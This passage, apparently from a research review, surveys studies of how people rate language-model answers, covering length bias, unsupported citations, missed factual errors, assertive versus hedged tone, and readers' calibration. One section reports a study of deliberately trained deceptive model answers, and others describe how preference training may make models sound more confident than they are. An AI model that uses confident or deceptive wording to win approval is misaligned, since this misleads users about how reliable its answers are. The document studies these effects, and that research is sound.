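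Length also helps less where extra text is less useful. On Compar:IA, one standard deviation more length raised the odds of winning by 44.6% among shorter answers but by only 6.3% among longer ones. This gap makes sense if short answers often leave something out and long ones rarely do, whereas a fixed preference for more text would not produce it.

In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern on a branch of Arena for models that search the web. Longer answers did better even on simple factual questions, but the coefficient for length was 0.156 on those questions, compared with 0.334 across all prompts. People who ask when something happened seem to want less elaboration than people who ask for advice.

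Fradkin and colleagues found that the longer answer wins 60% of votes when accuracy is equal, so voters reward length for reasons other than its connection with judged accuracy. Completeness may be one of those reasons, and the finding therefore doesn't show that voters prefer length for its own sake. The researchers told the AI judge to score only correctness and to ignore length and helpfulness, so a single correct sentence and a correct page can both score 10, even if only the page covers what the user asked.

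Length probably reflects both thoroughness and padding. Removing all of its influence from the rankings would penalise a model for answering thoroughly, and leaving it in would reward padding. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing the raw and adjusted rankings side by side, which would show readers how much a model's position depends on the adjustment. A better adjustment would have to account for whether each extra passage helped the user. Researchers could estimate this by asking voters which parts of an answer they used, or by deleting passages and seeing whether new voters noticed the loss.

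### Citations that do not support the claim

A citation should be a better reason for trust than length or bold text, because a reader can use it to check the claim. Its value as evidence depends on whether the source supports the claim. Miroyan and colleagues tested whether votes reflect that support by collecting about 12,000 votes over seven weeks in spring 2025 on 13 models with web search.

Answers with more citations won more often. For about 800 conversations, the researchers used a language model to split each answer into claims and classify whether the web page cited for each claim supported it, contradicted it or was irrelevant. They then added the number of citations of each kind to the Bradley–Terry model. The coefficients for supporting and irrelevant citations were nearly the same, at 0.29 and 0.27. Contradicting citations had no significant effect.

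Citations that do not support the claim are therefore associated with winning votes almost as strongly as citations that do. Some irrelevant citations were on a related subject but did not establish the point, and in other cases the answer differed slightly from the source. A voter would have to open the page and read it carefully to notice. Most voters probably treat the presence of a citation as evidence for the claim.

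This result is also a correlation. Voters may have rewarded broader coverage, which leaves room for more citations of every kind. The lack of a penalty for contradicting citations is also weaker evidence than it seems, because a small sample can easily miss a real effect. Still, if voters were checking sources, supporting citations should have had a clear advantage over irrelevant ones, and they did not.

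Answers did slightly better when they cited technology sites, community blogs or social media, and slightly worse when they cited Wikipedia. Miroyan and colleagues read some of the losing answers and found that the Wikipedia articles were often too broad for the question, or too old for a question about current events, so the result need not mean that voters distrust Wikipedia.

Fradkin and colleagues found that users disagreed more about links than about any other feature they measured. On average, links made almost no difference to users' choices, but some users strongly favoured answers with links and others strongly disliked them. The study's choice model gives a link the same value whether or not it works, so it would reward broken or invented links when the user likes links.

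### Errors that voters do not see

An AI judge can score a hundred thousand answers, but it may miss the same errors that voters miss. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, checked facts by hand in a random sample of 50 conversations from PRISM, a dataset of people in 75 countries talking to language models and rating them. They spent up to 30 minutes on each claim looking for a reputable source.

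Most of the conversations were about recommendations, feelings or opinions. The researchers found 12 responses that made factual claims, and nine contained at least one error. Most of the errors were plausible, such as a number that was slightly off or an invented book by a real author. Two errors concerned health, with one response understating deaths from pregnancy in the US and another naming the wrong source for advice on sugar.

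In two cases, the user chose the response with the most mistakes. A vote can therefore favour the less accurate answer in ordinary use, but two cases are too few to estimate how often this happens. The error rate is also very uncertain, since nine errors in 12 responses give a 95% interval of about 43% to 95%. Newer models may do better.

The individual conversations are more informative than the totals. One user, who knew a great deal about Italian comics, questioned the model until it made something up, and could detect an error that most voters would have missed. Another asked whether COVID vaccines were safe and dismissed the factually correct replies as propaganda. Better information in the replies would not have been enough to gain that user's trust.

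These users cared about the truth. When PRISM asked 1,500 people in an open question how an AI model should behave, 49% asked for truthfulness, more than twice as many as asked for anything else. Some also wanted the model to admit when it was unsure. People can want accurate answers and still vote for inaccurate ones, because they vote based on what they can tell from the page. Voters on Arena face the same limit and, as with the television question, more votes would not remove it.

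### Rising standards, steady rankings

Voters' standards can also change while the models stay the same. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied 1,260,967 Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024. It included only models with fixed versions, such as dated releases that the developer does not update, and tracked how voters judged each pair of models over time.

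For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month; the average share was 17.1%. Fourteen pairs had enough votes in both years to compare directly, and the share rose in every one, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. In 2024, which accounts for 92% of the votes, the share rose by 1.91 points a month, but the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend. That share had fallen in the early months of the data, when there were few votes and few models.

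Chen and colleagues explain this with a simple model in which each voter has a minimum standard. Voters reject both answers if neither meets it, and otherwise pick the better one. If the standard rises, voters reject more pairs but may still consider the same answer better. They would also reject more pairs if they examined answers more closely and found more faults, and the data cannot separate the two explanations.

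The rise remained when the researchers adjusted for the language, subject and difficulty of the prompts, and when they looked only at easy questions in English, so it doesn't seem to come only from harder prompts making the same models fail more often. It also appeared when they followed the same voters, identified by network address, so a change in who was voting cannot fully explain it. The later new visitors arrived, the more likely their first vote on a given pair was to reject both answers.

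Meanwhile, the models on the site were improving quickly. An average model from August 2024 would be expected to beat one from May 2023 about 78% of the time. But visitors' expectations roughly kept up with this progress, and they rejected both answers in 20.6% of all votes in August 2024, compared with 19.4% in May 2023.

Ratings of trustworthiness on a fixed scale could drift in the same way, although Chen and colleagues did not test this. An unchanged model might average 4 out of 5 one year and 3.5 the next. Comparing models in the same period avoids the problem. Researchers can also keep some old models in the study as a reference. Chen and colleagues estimated the drift from other pairs and subtracted it, which reduced the average rise on a model's own pairs from 1.40 points a month to 0.19.

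A steady ranking is not necessarily an accurate one. If voters always favour longer answers, that preference will hold the ranking steady as well.

### Private testing and near-identical models

Developers can also influence a ranking by choosing which version of a model to publish. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that Arena let a small group of developers test several versions privately and publish only the score of the one they preferred. Meta, Google and Amazon were among the main beneficiaries. In a simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points, enough to raise a model's expected win rate against an equal opponent from 50% to 64%.

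Some of the gain from choosing the best score is luck, because every score has sampling error and the highest one is likely to be too high. In experiments on the live site, submitting several versions could bring an advantage even when the models were identical or nearly identical. But luck is unlikely to account for a 100-point gain once each version has many votes. The best of ten random draws from a bell curve is, on average, about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, so a 100-point gain requires scores with a standard deviation of about 65 points. Chance alone would produce that much spread only if each version had about 30 decisive votes. With thousands of votes, a gain of this size would come mostly from real differences in the qualities voters like, which include length and formatting as well as accuracy.

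Under LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy*, a publicly released model stays available on the site for at least two weeks after it joins the leaderboard. This gives the public time to vote on the released version, but it doesn't prevent a developer from using earlier private votes to decide which version to release.

Developers should also be careful when using leaderboard scores to compare a new version of a model with an old one. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, found that votes between closely related models are more one-sided than the scores imply. For versions of the same model, the log-odds of winning were 1.37 times as large as the Bradley–Terry model predicts. Based on the scores, Yi-Large-Preview had a 55% chance of beating Yi-Large, but it won 65% of their 229 decisive votes.

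Bakshi and colleagues suggest that this happens because people compare near-copies on the few details that differ. Two unrelated models differ in many ways, and voters weigh those differences by taste, which pulls the result towards an even split. When two models are similar, one visible improvement can decide most of the votes that are not ties. If the old and new versions of a model give the same facts in a different tone, those votes mainly measure which tone people prefer.

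## Experiments that change how an answer sounds

As with bold text on Compar:IA, researchers can't tell from votes alone whether a confident tone makes an answer win. To find out, they have to change the tone and keep the content the same.

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) varied five features of style, including length, list formatting and jargon. A language model rewrote an answer to exaggerate one feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. People compared the two rewritten versions. If they had compared the exaggerated version with the original, they might have reacted to side effects of rewriting as well as to the feature.

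Controlled pairs can give different results from ordinary preference data. In a dataset used to train reward models, people chose the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when the other answer had none. The correlation between jargon and people's choices was lower in the experiment, so ordinary answers with jargon may have had other merits. For lists, the correlation was higher in the experiment than in the ordinary data, where people chose them 65.5% of the time. This suggests that raters like the lists themselves. Bharadwaj and colleagues point out that people may notice a feature more when little else differs, so experiments can overstate its importance in everyday use.

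### What an overall score leaves out

In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) first measured how much different errors affect an overall rating. They used 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Most came from four language models, and the rest were reference texts from existing datasets.

One group of crowdworkers checked each text for ten types of error: harmful content, bad grammar or spelling, acting like a person or offering things a chatbot can't do, repetition, refusing a reasonable request, ignoring formatting instructions, going off topic, factual errors, misrepresenting the request, and self-contradiction. A different group scored overall quality from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important.

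The researchers had good reason to keep the groups apart. The error checkers also gave overall scores, and these correlated with the errors more strongly than the other group's scores did for almost every type of error. Looking for errors may have changed what the checkers valued. Part of the difference could also be a halo effect, since the same people gave both ratings.

Hosking and colleagues then estimated how many points each error costs:

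score = *b* − Σ *w*ₖ*e*ₖ

Here *b* is the score of a text without errors, *e*ₖ is 1 if the checkers found error *k* and 0 if they didn't, and *w*ₖ is the number of points lost for that error. The researchers used lasso regression, which sets the weights of weak predictors to zero.

Refusals lowered ratings the most. Factual errors and misrepresentations of the request lowered them much less, and the lasso regression gave four other types of error no weight. Those zeros mean little because the errors were rare, appearing in less than 1% of the texts according to Hosking and colleagues. With the penalty they chose, and on the usual definition of lasso, an error that rare would get no weight even if it lowered the rating by a full point. But rarity can't explain the low weight for factual errors, because the checkers recorded them in about 6% of the texts, three times as often as refusals.

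As on Arena, raters may not mind factual errors much, or may not notice them. The checkers' agreement, corrected for chance, was lowest on factual errors (0.64) and highest on refusals (0.94), which are easy to recognise.

As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed raters an answer that the same model had written for a different request. Raters correctly marked these answers as off topic, but they also marked them as factually wrong more often than other answers. The instructions told raters to judge facts regardless of the request, so an accurate summary of the wrong article should have counted as accurate. A bad first impression apparently affected how raters judged the facts.

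### Making answers more or less assertive

In their second experiment, Hosking and colleagues gave the models extra instructions that the raters could not see. They told the models to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", as if they knew the topic very well, or "in a cautious, defensive and uncertain way", as if the topic were unfamiliar. In other instructions, they asked for simple words, as if for a child, or for long words and technical terms, as if from an expert. Separate groups rated the overall quality, errors and tone of 1,500 answers.

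The instructions could also change how many errors the answers contained, so the researchers carefully checked a sample of 300 themselves. These are the shares of answers with a factual error, excluding refusals:

| Extra instruction | Crowdworkers' count | Researchers' count |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
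| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

In answers written without extra instructions, the crowdworkers recorded about a fifth as many factual errors as the researchers did. That fraction was more than half for cautious answers and less than a tenth for assertive ones. Simple or complex language made little difference to the crowdworkers' count.

The crowdworkers had instructions to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. But they earned £0.60 for each pair of answers and typically made over £13 an hour, which implies that they usually spent less than three minutes on a pair. In that time they had to check two answers for seven types of error.

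The researchers' own percentages are rough because they represent only 6 errors in 48 cautious answers and 14 in 57 assertive ones. A difference of that size could be chance, so the experiment doesn't establish that the assertive answers were less accurate. But they looked more accurate to the crowd, and there was no sign that they were.

It is also unclear whether a cautious tone helped people find errors. It may have made them more suspicious of every cautious answer, including the correct ones, which would also raise the number of errors they reported. Finding out which happened would require comparing the crowd's verdict on each answer with the researchers'.

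The results for repetition suggest that the crowdworkers missed errors for reasons beyond a lack of knowledge. Anyone can spot repetition by reading the answer, but the crowdworkers found it in only 1.2% of assertive answers, while the researchers found it in 10.5%. For answers written with no extra instruction, the figures were much closer, at 3.2% and 5.1%. The assertive tone may have made people read less critically, although these percentages also come from small samples.

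The instructions changed the content of the answers as well as their tone. Refusals rose from 3.5% to 24% when the models had to be cautious, and the remaining cautious answers tended to be shorter, with fewer claims that could be wrong. When the researchers asked the Command model how to make sloe gin, its cautious answer claimed little knowledge of the drink and explained how to make ordinary gin instead. A rater who marked that answer down was responding to its content as well as its tone. This matters especially for the overall quality scores, which were lowest for cautious answers and only slightly higher than normal for assertive ones.

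### Early evidence about training on preferences

If raters prefer assertive answers, training on their ratings could make models more assertive. Hosking and colleagues found that overall quality correlated at 0.68 with assertiveness and 0.53 with complexity. However, raters scored assertiveness under the label "Persuasiveness", based on how "assertive and persuasive" the answer was. People may call an answer persuasive because it is good, so some of the correlation with assertiveness may come from the question's wording.

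Hosking and colleagues also compared Llama 2 13B Chat, which Meta had trained with RLHF, with Command 52B. For a given level of quality, Llama 2's answers were more assertive. The researchers took this as preliminary evidence that RLHF raises assertiveness more than it raises quality.

The comparison is weak because the two models differ in size, training data and much else. Command had also learned from preference ratings, though not through the same kind of RLHF. Two of the three researchers worked at Cohere, the company that makes Command, so they had an interest in the result.

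Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, made a better comparison, using GPT-3 models from the same family at different stages of training. The base model and the one trained only on instructions expressed uncertainty more often than certainty. After RLHF, the pattern reversed. They also found a slight bias against hedges in human preference data, but no preference for phrases such as "I'm certain" over plain statements. If this is typical, training on ratings would tend to remove expressions of doubt rather than add expressions of certainty.

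All these models date from 2023 or earlier, so the error rates in the table should not be applied to current ones. The findings about readers may stay valid longer. In the more recent Arena votes, Fradkin and colleagues found only a small average penalty for hedging. This suggests that the strong caution in Hosking's experiment, which included refusals and shorter answers, is a poor guide to how much an ordinary "probably" lowers an answer's rating.

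### Factual errors against short or ungrammatical answers

Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, varied both facts and style to compare how each affected ratings. They had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions in 12 versions, then checked and edited the answers. Half the versions were about 100 words long and half about 50. Some were correct, some contained factual errors, and others were correct but had the spelling or grammar mistakes of an English learner. One answer with major errors, to a question about dealing with stress, recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", an invented combination of flute-playing and yoga.

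The judges were 377 crowdworkers, 20 experts and two AI models, GPT-4 and Claude-1. The "experts" had at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country, but no special knowledge of the subjects. Wu and Aji turned the pairwise choices into Elo ratings, the scale that chess players use, on which a lead of 100 points means an expected score of 64%, counting a tie as half a win:

| Version | Crowd | Experts | GPT-4 | Claude-1 |
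|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1091 | 1162 | 1482 | 1320 |
| Correct, half the length | 970 | 1029 | 1096 | 1052 |
| One minor factual error | 1074 | 1137 | 1415 | 1265 |
| Several minor factual errors | 1032 | 1024 | 1206 | 1182 |
| Several major factual errors | 1025 | 892 | 861 | 979 |
| Correct, with spelling mistakes | 1041 | 1138 | 1213 | 1126 |
| Correct, with grammar mistakes | 1015 | 1108 | 771 | 904 |

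Factual errors hardly affect the crowd's ratings. Those ratings imply that a correct answer would score only 59% against one with several major errors, while the experts' ratings imply 83%. Most people could doubt the coffee advice without looking it up, so careless reading must have been part of the problem.

Random choices would bring all the ratings closer together without changing their order, but the crowd's order differed from the experts'. Among the crowd, halving the length of a correct answer lowered its rating by 121 points, while major errors lowered ratings by only 66. Among the experts, the drops were 133 points for halving the length and 270 for major errors. The experts' figures are less precise because they judged only 200 pairs, but the gap between 133 and 270 is large.

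Wu and Aji summarize their results as showing that answers with factual errors were rated above short or ungrammatical ones, but this fits some judges better than others. The experts rated ungrammatical but correct answers well above those with major errors. The crowd workers rated the two about equally, and GPT-4 rated the ungrammatical ones lower.

Short answers may also have lost because they left out useful advice. Bharadwaj and colleagues later ran an experiment in which the longer versions had redundant phrases, and their results suggest that people don't simply reward style. Across all five exaggerated features, the correlation with people's choices was slightly negative, at −0.12. A reward model's choices correlated positively with the same features, at +0.36.

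### Asking about accuracy separately

Wu and Aji next asked for separate judgments of accuracy, helpfulness and language. In GPT-4's overall ratings, long answers with several minor errors had beaten short correct ones by 1206 to 1096. When GPT-4 judged only accuracy, the short correct answers led by 1158 to 993. Ungrammatical but correct answers also moved well ahead of those with major errors.

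The crowdworkers did not improve. Even when rating accuracy, they rated long answers with several minor errors (1036) above short correct answers (963). Short answers with several major errors scored only 8 points below the short correct ones.

Asking about accuracy separately helps when a judge has noticed an error but given more weight to something else. For example, GPT-4's explanations sometimes mentioned factual errors in the answer it preferred. A separate question can't reveal errors the judge hasn't noticed.

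### Which deceptive answer would people follow?

*Confidently Deceptive* (Asad, Obadinma and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people favour answers that a model would defend more firmly. Each pair contained two answers to the same prompt, one from the open model Qwen3-32B and one from a version of it the researchers had trained on unethical choices. An AI monitor had judged both answers deceptive. Each model had reported its "commitment", meaning how firmly it could defend its answer if challenged, whether or not the answer was true.

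The readers were student volunteers who did not see these reports. They chose the response more likely to "influence your own thinking or decision", or said that both were equally convincing. They chose the response with the higher stated commitment in 78% of the comparisons that counted.

That percentage comes from a small study in which 15 annotators made 64 judgments of 60 pairs. In 13 judgments, the two answers had the same stated commitment, and in another four the annotator found both equally convincing. In the remaining 47, annotators found the higher-commitment answer more convincing 37 times. The 95% interval runs from 64% to 89%, so the preference is unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is uncertain.

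Asad and colleagues acknowledge that the study doesn't show that commitment caused the preference. The two models may have written differently in other ways. One reader preferred an answer for its "engaging and motivational" tone, and another for its clearer justification as well as its assertiveness. In a separate test on 231 answers, stated commitment correlated at only 0.32 with how confident the answers sounded to readers. An experiment like Hosking's could test the cause more directly by changing the wording of a single deceptive answer. Both answers in each pair were deceptive, so the result doesn't show whether people would choose a deceptive answer over an honest one.

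### When confidence is a reasonable cue

If confident answers are usually right, readers who can't check an answer can sensibly judge it by how confident it sounds, as people often do with one another. Their preference for confident answers would then be a rough preference for accurate ones rather than a bias.

Zhou and colleagues' tests of nine models from 2023 give this argument some support. They asked the models four-option multiple-choice questions, using many different prompts, most of which encouraged the models to express how certain they were. Answers that expressed certainty were right 53% of the time, and hedged answers 32% of the time. If a reader sees one answer of each kind, exactly one of them is right, and the answers are otherwise unrelated, then choosing the confident one will be correct about 71% of the time.

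Trusting the confident wording would be a mistake, because 47% of the confident answers were wrong. The wording helped somewhat to distinguish right answers from wrong ones, but it was badly calibrated.

Zhou and colleagues also tested how people use the cue. In a game about obscure capital cities, players saw an AI agent's answer and decided whether to rely on it or look it up later. They gained a point for relying on a right answer and lost one for relying on a wrong one. When the agent was confident only about right answers and hedged only wrong ones, the best strategy was to follow its confidence, and players made the best choice 97% of the time.

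In another version, the agent gave five confident wrong answers during the first 20 of 50 rounds, and players relied on them 73% of the time. In the last 30 rounds, the agent's confidence again matched whether its answers were right, but players made the best choice only 86% of the time. When the five misleading answers were instead correct but hedged, players recovered fully, making the best choice in 98% of the later rounds. Overconfidence therefore harmed players' later choices more than underconfidence did, at least in a game of this length.

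The cue also fails when models rarely express doubt. With an ordinary prompt, only 5% of the answers in Zhou and colleagues' tests expressed any certainty or uncertainty. In a test where people saw only the opening words of an answer, they relied on plain statements nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on "I'm certain", so a model can seem sure of its answers without saying that it is.

Tone doesn't indicate accuracy if someone has chosen it for other reasons. Hosking and colleagues used one sentence of instructions to request an authoritative tone from a model. A company can do the same, and readers will not see the instruction. Tone is also a weak sign of deception. Asad and colleagues' annotators rated the confidence of answers they judged deceptive at 7.4 out of 10 on average, compared with 7.9 for other answers.

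Even sincere hedges can be hard to interpret. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) found that a model can use the same hedging phrase at very different levels of internal confidence on different sets of questions. Someone who learns what a model's "probably" means on easy questions may misread it on hard ones.

*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) compared hedges added only to an AI partner's mistakes with hedges placed according to the model's own uncertainty. Hedging only the mistakes reduced people's acceptance of them from 59% to 34%, with no significant change for correct contributions. When hedges followed the model's uncertainty, 69% of them fell on actual mistakes. Acceptance of the correct contributions that were hedged dropped from 87% to 49%, while acceptance of the hedged mistakes dropped only from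 57% to 41%. The results for the model's own hedges were not statistically significant, but they illustrate how misplaced hedges can reduce trust in correct contributions.

Raters who reward confident wording can also make it a weaker sign that an answer is correct. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, 20% of answers expressed certainty and 14% expressed doubt. If the models had learned to word all the doubtful answers confidently, without getting more of them right, the accuracy of their confident answers would have fallen from 53% to about 44%. Readers would then have less reason to trust confident answers, and no hedges to help them identify the less reliable ones.

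*Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment by Kim and colleagues in which a model answered search questions with first-person hedges. The hedges made users' own answers more accurate but lowered their confidence in the model's answers and their willingness to act on them. If the researchers had asked only which answer people trusted more, people would have favored the answers without hedges.

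## Studies that compare readers' confidence with the truth

Votes and ratings show which answers people prefer, but not how firmly they believe them. Some researchers instead ask readers how likely an answer is to be right, or whether they would rely on it without checking it. They then compare these judgments with an answer key, so they can score readers' confidence the same way as a model's.

### The calibration gap and the discrimination gap

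Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people in the US to estimate the probability that answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o were right. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* (UC Irvine, 2025). Each participant saw 40 questions, each with a model's answer and explanation. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, while GPT-4o gave short answers to trivia questions. Participants could not see the model's internal confidence, which the researchers calculated from token probabilities.

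The calibration gap is the difference between how well readers' confidence matches the model's accuracy and how well the model's own confidence does. Steyvers and colleagues measured it by comparing the two expected calibration errors. The discrimination gap is the equivalent difference in AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. These are the results, including those for explanations worded to match the model's confidence:

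| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE (lower is better): model | 0.104 | 0.154 | 0.141 |
| ECE: readers, ordinary explanations | 0.264 | 0.291 | 0.165 |
| ECE: readers, matched wording | 0.150 | 0.225 | 0.111 |
| AUROC (higher is better): model | 0.751 | 0.746 | 0.781 |
| AUROC: readers, ordinary explanations | 0.589 | 0.602 | 0.593 |
| AUROC: readers, matched wording | 0.694 | 0.652 | 0.689 |

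With ordinary explanations, the calibration gap was 0.16 for GPT-3.5 and 0.14 for PaLM 2, mainly because readers overestimated the models' accuracy. The gap was only 0.02 for GPT-4o, but that model's own confidence was also poorly calibrated and tended to be too low, so the small gap doesn't mean that readers judged GPT-4o well.

The discrimination gap was between 0.14 and 0.19 for all three models. Given a right answer and a wrong one, readers would have been more confident in the right one only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a subject were not clearly better at this.

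The choice of questions probably explains some of the overestimation. Steyvers and colleagues wanted an even spread of model confidence, so they included more hard questions than usual. GPT-4o got 63% of the selected trivia questions right, compared with 85% of the larger sample they came from. A reader used to the model's normal performance would have expected too much of it. But that reader could still have rated right answers higher than wrong ones, so the selection doesn't explain the discrimination gap well.

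### Longer explanations and matched wording

In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanations and the certainty they expressed. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34. The shortest version gave no reasons and was about nine words long, for example "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]".

Readers were more confident in answers with longer explanations, but no better at telling which were right. Their AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the nine-word statements, a difference that could easily be chance. The readers apparently couldn't judge the reasons in the explanations, and the extra text made wrong answers more believable as well as right ones.

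The expressed certainty strongly affected readers, who gave "I am sure" the highest probabilities, "I am somewhat sure" lower ones, and "I am not sure" the lowest. Participants saw these phrases regardless of the model's internal confidence, so the researchers simulated a better system by keeping only the ratings where the phrase matched that confidence. For GPT-3.5, they kept "not sure" when the model's confidence was 65% or less, "somewhat sure" between 65% and 75%, and "sure" above that. In this subset, readers' calibration and discrimination improved for all three models, and their confidence in GPT-4o's answers was better calibrated than the model's own.

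The simulation somewhat overstates the benefit of matched wording, because the researchers chose the cut-offs that gave the best results on the same ratings. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried, readers of GPT-3.5's explanations had an ECE of 0.20 and an AUROC of 0.65, which is still better than with ordinary explanations. The instructions to sound unsure also sometimes changed the content. One of GPT-3.5's "not sure" explanations gave reasons against its own answer and ended by supporting another.

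Wording matched to a model's confidence can only be as informative as that confidence. Across published studies of realistic factual questions, Yona and colleagues found that models' AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones, was mostly between 0.70 and 0.85. Recent models' stated confidence also needs correcting before anyone puts it into words. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) found that all eight models it tested were overconfident on one benchmark. The best calibrated, Claude Sonnet 5, was overconfident by ten percentage points.

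Matched wording did not improve the participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions either. It helped them recognise doubtful answers, but they rarely had a better answer to give instead. Across the multiple-choice experiments, participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions.

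### Which answers a reader believes

Early in the capital-cities game run by Zhou and colleagues, players relied on 81% of an overconfident agent's confident answers, although only 66% of those answers were right. The number of answers people believe is only part of the problem.

A reader might believe 85 of a model's 100 answers when 65 are right. If this reader tells right answers from wrong ones about as well as Steyvers's participants did with ordinary explanations, about 59 of those 85 answers will be right and 26 will be wrong.

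The model's developer could reduce the total to 65 by attaching the same warning to every answer, which makes the reader more sceptical of all of them. Or the developer could match the wording of each answer to the model's confidence. The last row assumes that the reader then discriminates about as well as Steyvers's participants did with matched wording for GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o:

| | Right answers believed | Wrong answers believed | Share of believed answers that are right |
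|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary wording | 59 | 26 | 69% |
| Same warning on every answer | 45 | 20 | 69% |
| Matched wording | 51 | 14 | 78% |

With either change, the reader believes 65 answers, which is also the number that are right. A survey that asked only how much people trusted the model could find the same drop in trust for both. But the general warning makes the reader reject 14 more right answers and 6 more wrong ones, while matched wording makes the reader reject 8 more right answers and 12 more wrong ones.

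Whether lower trust is better depends partly on how much harm mistakes do. If believing a wrong answer does as much harm as believing a right one does good, readers are worse off with the general warning than with ordinary wording, and better off with matched wording. If a wrong answer does three times as much harm, as it might with a medicine dose, ordinary wording produces more harm (78) than benefit (59). The general warning reduces the harm to 60 and the benefit to 45, so the harm is still greater. Only matched wording produces more benefit (51) than harm (42).

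More scepticism is also worthwhile when readers can look up the answer, because they then lose only a few minutes by rejecting a right one. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) similarly notes that whether reliance is appropriate depends on the task and on the accuracy of the advice. A trust score doesn't include information about either.

### Hedges that lowered trust and raised accuracy

In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested hedges with 404 people in the US, who answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and could use any sources they liked. Three groups also saw answers, half of them wrong, that the researchers had collected from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing in 2023 and presented as the work of a fictional search engine.

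One group saw the answers without hedges. In another, half the answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". A third group saw impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The fourth group had no AI answers. These are the estimated averages, with ratings on scales from 1 to 5:

| | No hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
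| Gave the same answer as the AI | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Confidence in the AI's answers | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 | – |
| Belief that the AI is trustworthy | 3.90 | 3.86 | 4.00 | – |
| Willingness to use the AI | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | – |
| Own answer correct | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| Own answer correct when the AI was right | 88.5% | 90.2% | 88.7% | 77.9% |
| Own answer correct when the AI was wrong | 33.0% | 47.8% | 40.1% | 64.7% |

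As mentioned earlier, first-person hedges lowered people's confidence in the AI's answers but made their own answers more accurate. People also agreed with the AI less often. Almost all the improvement in accuracy came from questions the AI got wrong. Impersonal hedges had no significant effects compared with no hedges. But when the researchers compared the two kinds directly, the only significant difference was in people's willingness to use the AI, so the results aren't good evidence that first-person hedges work better.

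The result also depends on which question researchers ask about trust. First-person hedges made people less willing to use the system but hardly changed how trustworthy they thought it was.

The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedge gave no information about whether an answer was right. The hedges probably helped by prompting people to check. In the first-person group, people reported searching the internet themselves for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones. On questions where the AI's answer had no hedge, this group was right about 74% of the time, compared with 64% in the group that saw no hedges. The hedges may therefore have made people more careful throughout.

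Extra caution is especially useful when half the AI's answers are wrong. According to *I'm Not Sure, But…*, an impersonal hedge raised people's accuracy from 33% to 48% when the AI's answer was wrong, but lowered it from 95% to 83% when the answer was right. If those effects were the same at other error rates, adding hedges at random would help only if the system was wrong more than about 43% of the time. With a more accurate system, the hedges would have to be mainly on wrong answers to help.

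Greater accuracy could also have made the AI worth using. People without it did better overall because its wrong answers misled the other groups more than its right answers helped them. Based on the results without hedges, the AI would have had to answer about three-quarters of the questions correctly for people to do better with it than without it. This estimate assumes that people would trust a more accurate AI as much as they trusted this one.

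Showing uncertainty doesn't always make people more cautious. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people similar medical questions, again with half the AI's answers wrong, but displayed the model's own uncertainty instead of random hedges. Highlighting the words where the model's uncertainty was high made people agree with the AI more. An uncertainty score for the whole answer didn't increase agreement, but it made people less confident in their own answers. Neither display reliably improved accuracy. Perhaps highlighting a few doubtful words makes the rest of an answer seem reliable.

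### What probability a hedge conveys

To match its wording to its confidence, a model needs phrases that readers interpret in roughly the same way. *Probing neural language models for understanding of words of estimative probability* (2022) reproduces figures from a 2015 survey that asked people what probability they attached to common phrases:

| Phrase | Median | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 95% | ±11 points |
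| Highly likely | 90% | ±8 |
| Likely | 70% | ±11 |
| Probably | 70% | ±13 |
| Better than even | 60% | ±9 |
| About even | 50% | ±5 |
| Probably not | 25% | ±14 |
| Unlikely | 20% | ±15 |

A typical reader takes "probably" to mean a 70% chance of being right. That reader will therefore underestimate a model's accuracy by 20 points if its "probably" answers are right 90% of the time, and overestimate it by 20 points if they are right half the time. Even if the model uses the word only for answers with a 70% chance of being right, some readers will be too confident and others too doubtful because they interpret the word differently.

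Some words are much vaguer. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) cites research in which "possible" corresponded to anything from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. People also read the same phrase as a higher probability when it describes a common event than a rare one.

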